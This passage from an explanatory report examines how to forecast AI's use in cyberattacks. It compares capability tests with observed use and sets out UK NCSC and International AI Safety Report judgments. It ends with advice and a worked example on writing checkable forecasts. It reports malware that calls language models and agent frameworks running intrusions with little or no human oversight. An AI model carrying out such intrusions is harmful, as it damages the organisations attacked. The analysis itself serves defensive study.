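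Todd's finding does not apply directly to attacks, though. The forecasts he scored were mainly about how capable AI would become and how fast the industry would grow, and none predicted how many hospitals criminals would extort. Capabilities rose faster than most forecasters expected, but attackers exploited about as many flaws soon after publication as before. A forecaster could have underestimated AI progress and overestimated its effect on crime in the same year.

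Tests can also overstate or understate how useful a model would be in real attacks. A practice exercise is easier in some ways, because it has a planted flaw, a guaranteed solution and no defender watching. But a real attacker can try ten thousand organisations and needs to breach only the weakest, so a model that fails most exercises might still be useful.

The disagreement comes down to how long it takes for a capability to be put to use, and there is little evidence on that delay. MalTerminal, probably the earliest known malware to call a language model, seems to date from before November 2023. Google found APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, at least 19 months later. The gap was shorter with agents. Anthropic detected the Claude Code campaign in September 2025, and by August 2026, about 11 months later, attackers were using the open-source tool ARTEX against several sectors. The two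 gaps are not strictly comparable, because the second measures spread between attackers rather than the step from prototype to attack. Both examples also leave out prototypes that never led to use, which makes the process look faster and more certain than it is.

Observed use is the better guide to how often attackers will use AI next quarter, because habits change slowly and records of recent attacks, though incomplete, measure use directly. Capability tests, with an allowance for delay, are better for predicting when a new use of AI will first appear, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Neither is good evidence of how much harm AI adds, which requires comparing attacks with and without AI.

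### Two official assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published a forecast in May 2025 covering the period to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that cyber threats would become more frequent and intense as a result. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, which on the British government's scale still means a chance of roughly 25–35%.

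It is unclear whether exploit_agent counts against that forecast. The published evidence places it between Recorded Future's Levels 4 and 5, which leaves both "advanced" and "end-to-end" in doubt. Even if a future investigation confirmed both, one event with a forecast probability of about 30% would not be very surprising. The word "automated" raises the same difficulty in Mancini's account of Google's own scale. Google placed the threat at its Stage 5, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, but its public statement described frameworks that work "without human involvement". Both can be right if a person starts the framework and then leaves it alone. Recorded Future's Level 5 applies only when there is no human oversight, so it is not equivalent to Google's Stage 5.

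The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, makes distinctions similar to those in this section. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish. It drew on tests such as hacking competitions to assess what models can do. It also reported no known attack that AI had carried out autonomously from start to finish, but that finding dates from February 2026 and needs rechecking after the autumn's cases.

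Both assessments are firm about the use of AI and cautious about the rest. Still, the British one predicts more frequent and intense threats, while the international one treats the effect on overall harm as unsettled. They differ partly because an agency that advises companies on defence has to say what to prepare for, whereas a review of research can leave a question open.

### Writing a forecast that others can check

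Four habits would prevent most of the errors described above.

1. State the denominator. "Attackers use few AI tools" could refer to files on VirusTotal, to tools, to groups or to attacks. It also helps to give the count beside the share, since VulnCheck's share of early-exploited flaws fell while the number held steady.
2. Date the window. Give the months in which analysts collected the tools and the months in which they looked for victims, and name the models involved. EPSS does this well, because a probability for the next 30 days is right or wrong by a known date. "Attackers can't yet do this" has no such date, and people will still be quoting it after it stops being true.
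3. Say which of the five questions about operational use the forecast concerns. A bet on whether "AI-powered ransomware" will be common by 2028 could pay out on the first question alone, whether AI played any part, if a gang had once asked a chatbot to fix its code.
4. Name in advance the observation that would change the forecast, and by how much.

The last habit is the least common, so an example may help. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that break-ins run mainly by AI agents will be routine by the end of 2027, and decides to watch whether three incident response companies each report several such break-ins from their own investigations by June 2027. The forecaster thinks this is 80% likely if such attacks are becoming routine, and 30% likely if they are not, since companies like to publicise rare cases too. The forecast should then rise to 53% (0.24 out of 0.45) if the reports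 appear, and fall to 11% (0.06 out of 0.55) if they don't.

These inputs are invented, and another forecaster could reasonably think such reports 60% likely even if the attacks stay rare. The first outcome would then raise the forecast only to 36%. The two forecasters could agree on everything that happened and still differ by 17 points, but they would know they disagree about how readily companies publish, which they could look up.
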